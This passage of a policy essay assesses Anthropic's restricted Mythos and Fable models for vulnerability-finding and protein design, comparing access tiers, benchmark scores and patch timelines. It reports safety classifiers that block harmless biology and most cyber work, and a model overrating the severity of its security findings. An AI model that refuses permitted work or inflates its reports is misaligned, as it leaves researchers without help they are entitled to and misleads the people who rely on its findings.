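Many of the findings may also be less serious than Claude's ratings suggest. In September, Garrity looked at the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. Anthropic's newer scanning service had 34 published reports on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and hadn't yet assessed the other nine. Curl is well tested and may not be typical, but maintainers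 still spend time on every report they reject.

According to Anthropic's May update, companies used Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks through the Claude Security product. This was faster than patching that relied on volunteers, largely because the companies were fixing their own code, Anthropic says. The comparison suggests that the model isn't the main obstacle, and that many defenders may benefit more from a publicly available model and a team with time to fix things than from access to Mythos.

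Schneier, an early critic, calls the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Cloudflare's experience supports Schneier on finding bugs but not on turning them into working attacks. Schneier also objects that Anthropic expects people to trust its numbers without seeing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, but that doesn't explain why its dashboard and ledger disagree.

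### Results in biology

Evidence from biology comes mostly from Anthropic's own tests. In one, the company gave Mythos 5.1 open-source design tools and asked it to design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body. Designing a good binder is the first step towards many medicines. Two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory. Across 12 targets, nearly 50% of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. On three targets, the binding was ten times stronger than that of the best designs from public competitions, though Anthropic notes that for one of the three, a competition entry that attached to a different part of the target was about as good.

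That result is impressive, but it shows what the model can do for its developer. Anthropic enrolled the first outside scientists only in August, and there is no public count yet of what they have achieved.

Approved biologists may also gain more from having the safeguards lifted than from getting the restricted model. On a binder design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Mythos 5.1, which produced the laboratory results, scored 79.1%.

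Scientists without access can still get some of the benefits. Mythos 5.1 made seven open-source biology models run 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast without changing their results. The speedup cut the estimated computing cost of some analyses by 30% to 60%. Anthropic plans to publish these improvements, so a vaccine researcher who never gets approval could use the faster models, much as Firefox users benefit from Mozilla's access.

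### Harmless requests that get caught

Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions at launch, and Anthropic said they would sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure includes requests the classifiers were right to catch, so it isn't a false alarm rate. It is also an average across all users, which can hide a much higher rate in a small group. If biologists accounted for 2% of a service's sessions and every one of those sessions triggered the safeguards, those sessions would add only two percentage points to the average, even though the model would be useless to biologists for their work.

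Comparing Fable with Mythos gives another estimate of how much unvetted users lose, since the two differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. In November, newer versions of Fable and Mythos scored 74.6% and 75.3% on a test of computer-based scientific research. Most people therefore lose little, but the coding result suggests that the safeguards can also affect people who don't think of their work as cybersecurity.

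Anthropic has since made the classifiers more precise. In August, it cut biology fallbacks by 85%, which mainly helped patients, students and doctors. In September, it reported a reduction of about 60% for cybersecurity, which it describes both as fewer false positives and as fewer interventions per session for users of its coding tool, Claude Code.

Part of the drop in interventions came from Anthropic letting Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities, which the company had previously blocked on purpose. That change didn't make the classifier any better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic also hasn't said how many false alarms there were to begin with, so outsiders can't work out how many remain.

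The remaining errors in biology will be harder to remove because some legitimate work involves toxins and pathogens. Anthropic cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. A classifier that blocks help with toxins and pathogens will block some of this work even when it correctly identifies what a request is about.

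### Biologists and defenders left outside

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would send biology and chemistry questions to an older model. Biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus models through the summer, even when Anthropic offered scientists free and discounted subscriptions in August. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2.

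It is hard to say how much research this delayed. On the scientific research test, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. Opus 5 did the biology tasks in Fable 5's run, so the test doesn't show how good Fable 5 itself was at biology. Still, scientists using Opus 5 weren't obviously working with a much worse research assistant. The gap may have widened in September, when Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on the same test.

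Anthropic's own researchers didn't face the same limit as its customers. *Claude accelerates protein design* reports results from a combination of Mythos and Opus models, obtained while the company was blocking customers from using its most capable model for life science research. A developer needs to test its models, so some difference in access is unavoidable, but that difference becomes harder to justify if the developer starts competing with the laboratories it is keeping out.

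Defenders outside the programmes also face broad restrictions. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". The company tested this by giving Opus 5.5 the same 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench at different levels of access:

| Access | Tasks blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | All 50, at the first prompt | None |
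| Defense Access | 46 | Not reported |
| Red Team Access | None | 34 |
| No safeguards | None | 34 |

The safeguards did not reduce what Red Team users could do on this test. Defense Access users fared only slightly better than the public, which is partly by design, since the test concentrates on offensive work. An independent researcher who can get only the lowest tier may be able to analyse an attack but not realistically test a client's defences.

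Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview in April, but Anthropic didn't open its Mythos models to individual researchers and open-source maintainers until it introduced the October tiers. In the meantime, they could use public models and tools. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. The credits can pay for more scanning, but they should help with the shortage of people to write fixes only if there is also money to pay for those people's time.

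A small hospital with no security team probably couldn't have used Mythos well anyway. It gains when its suppliers fix their software, but only if somebody at the hospital installs the updates.

### What if other models can do the same?

Restriction achieves little if attackers can get the same help from a rival company or a downloaded model, because it then slows down mostly honest people. Anthropic supplied some of the best evidence for this objection when it argued against the June export controls on the grounds that rival models could find the same flaws Fable had found for Amazon's researchers. The argument was a good one, but it also makes Anthropic's own restrictions on finding such flaws look less useful.

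The argument is weaker for more advanced work. The flaws in Amazon's report were simple enough for a small model to exploit, but Cloudflare found that other leading models usually couldn't combine several flaws into a complete attack. Anthropic's current rules for Fable make the same distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them.

Vetted users can keep their lead even after a rival company catches up. In September, OpenAI restricted its Astra model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, so for a while two companies had such capabilities and neither offered them to everyone. The lead ends when someone offers a comparable model without effective safeguards, most likely by publishing its weights.

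It is uncertain how long vetted defenders will keep their lead. While its partners were still using Mythos Preview, Anthropic expected more developers to have models with similar cyber abilities within six to 12 months, according to SecurityBrief US. On that forecast, the lead will probably end between late 2026 and the middle of 2027. In biology, the lead may be shorter for factual knowledge. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b nearly matched the company's best closed model on one test of such knowledge in 2025, though answering questions is easier than designing a working protein.

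Evidence from actual attacks is inconclusive. Of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knows of only two that attackers have exploited, one in a publishing system and one in a file server. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the project aimed to fix flaws before attackers used them, so the number would also be low if the project had succeeded. The count also leaves out attacks on flaws that Anthropic never found.

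Attackers can do harm even without the restricted capabilities. For example, nothing suggests that the hacktivist with the stolen API keys had vetted access. At best, withholding the strongest capabilities keeps some attackers from doing things that weaker models can't help them do.

### What a delay is worth

The best reply to the objection is that a temporary lead has lasting value if defenders use it to fix flaws permanently. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argues that the number of defects is "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all" (The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*). If he is right, an attacker who gets an equally good model next year will find much less to exploit. New code brings new bugs, but Mozilla plans to have its system check that code before adding it to the browser.

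Whether a particular flaw benefits from the lead depends on a simple comparison:

time to find + verify + report + fix + install < length of the lead

A company that owns its code can easily meet this condition when the lead is six months. A volunteer project may not, even though maintainers take only two weeks on average to patch a severe bug found by Mythos Preview once they start. Most of the delay comes before maintainers start, because someone has to check the findings first, and after the patch is ready, because users put off the update. Giving the model to more people who look for bugs would do little to shorten either delay.

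Rushing to patch flaws also carries risks. Cloudflare reports that some security teams now aim to install a fix within two hours of a flaw becoming public. If testing the fix takes a day, they can meet that target only by skipping the tests. Cloudflare let the model write some patches, and a few fixed the original bug but broke something else. The company also recommends designing systems so that a single flaw doesn't give an attacker access to everything, which makes patching speed less important.

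The total number of flaws found is a poor measure of whether the lead was worth the restriction. A better measure would be the share of severe flaws that users had patched by the time a comparable model became available without safeguards. Researchers could estimate this by running each new open-weight model on pre-Glasswing versions of the software. If the model finds many of the same flaws and most users have already installed the fixes, the head start worked. If it finds them and they are still unpatched, users did not use the extra time the restriction gave them. If it can't find them, the lead has not ended yet.

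Anthropic already runs a test, CVE Rediscovery, that judging by its name measures how well models can find known vulnerabilities again. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 81.3%. Publishing scores for the best open-weight models on a test like this would show how quickly their lead is shrinking.

It would also help to compare break-ins at organisations with early access and at similar ones without it. Anthropic chose large, well-protected companies as its first partners, so simply comparing them with other organisations would make the programme look better than it was. A fairer test would compare the change in break-ins at organisations that joined in June with the change at similar organisations still waiting for approval.

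A delay has a different kind of value in biology because a head start for biologists doesn't steadily reduce the number of targets. Nobody can vaccinate people against a virus that doesn't exist yet. Governments could use the time to require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, or to prepare to make vaccines faster, and their progress on those measures would show whether the time was well spent. Even if they did neither, each year without a deliberate epidemic would be very valuable, but the risk would be just as high when the restriction ended.
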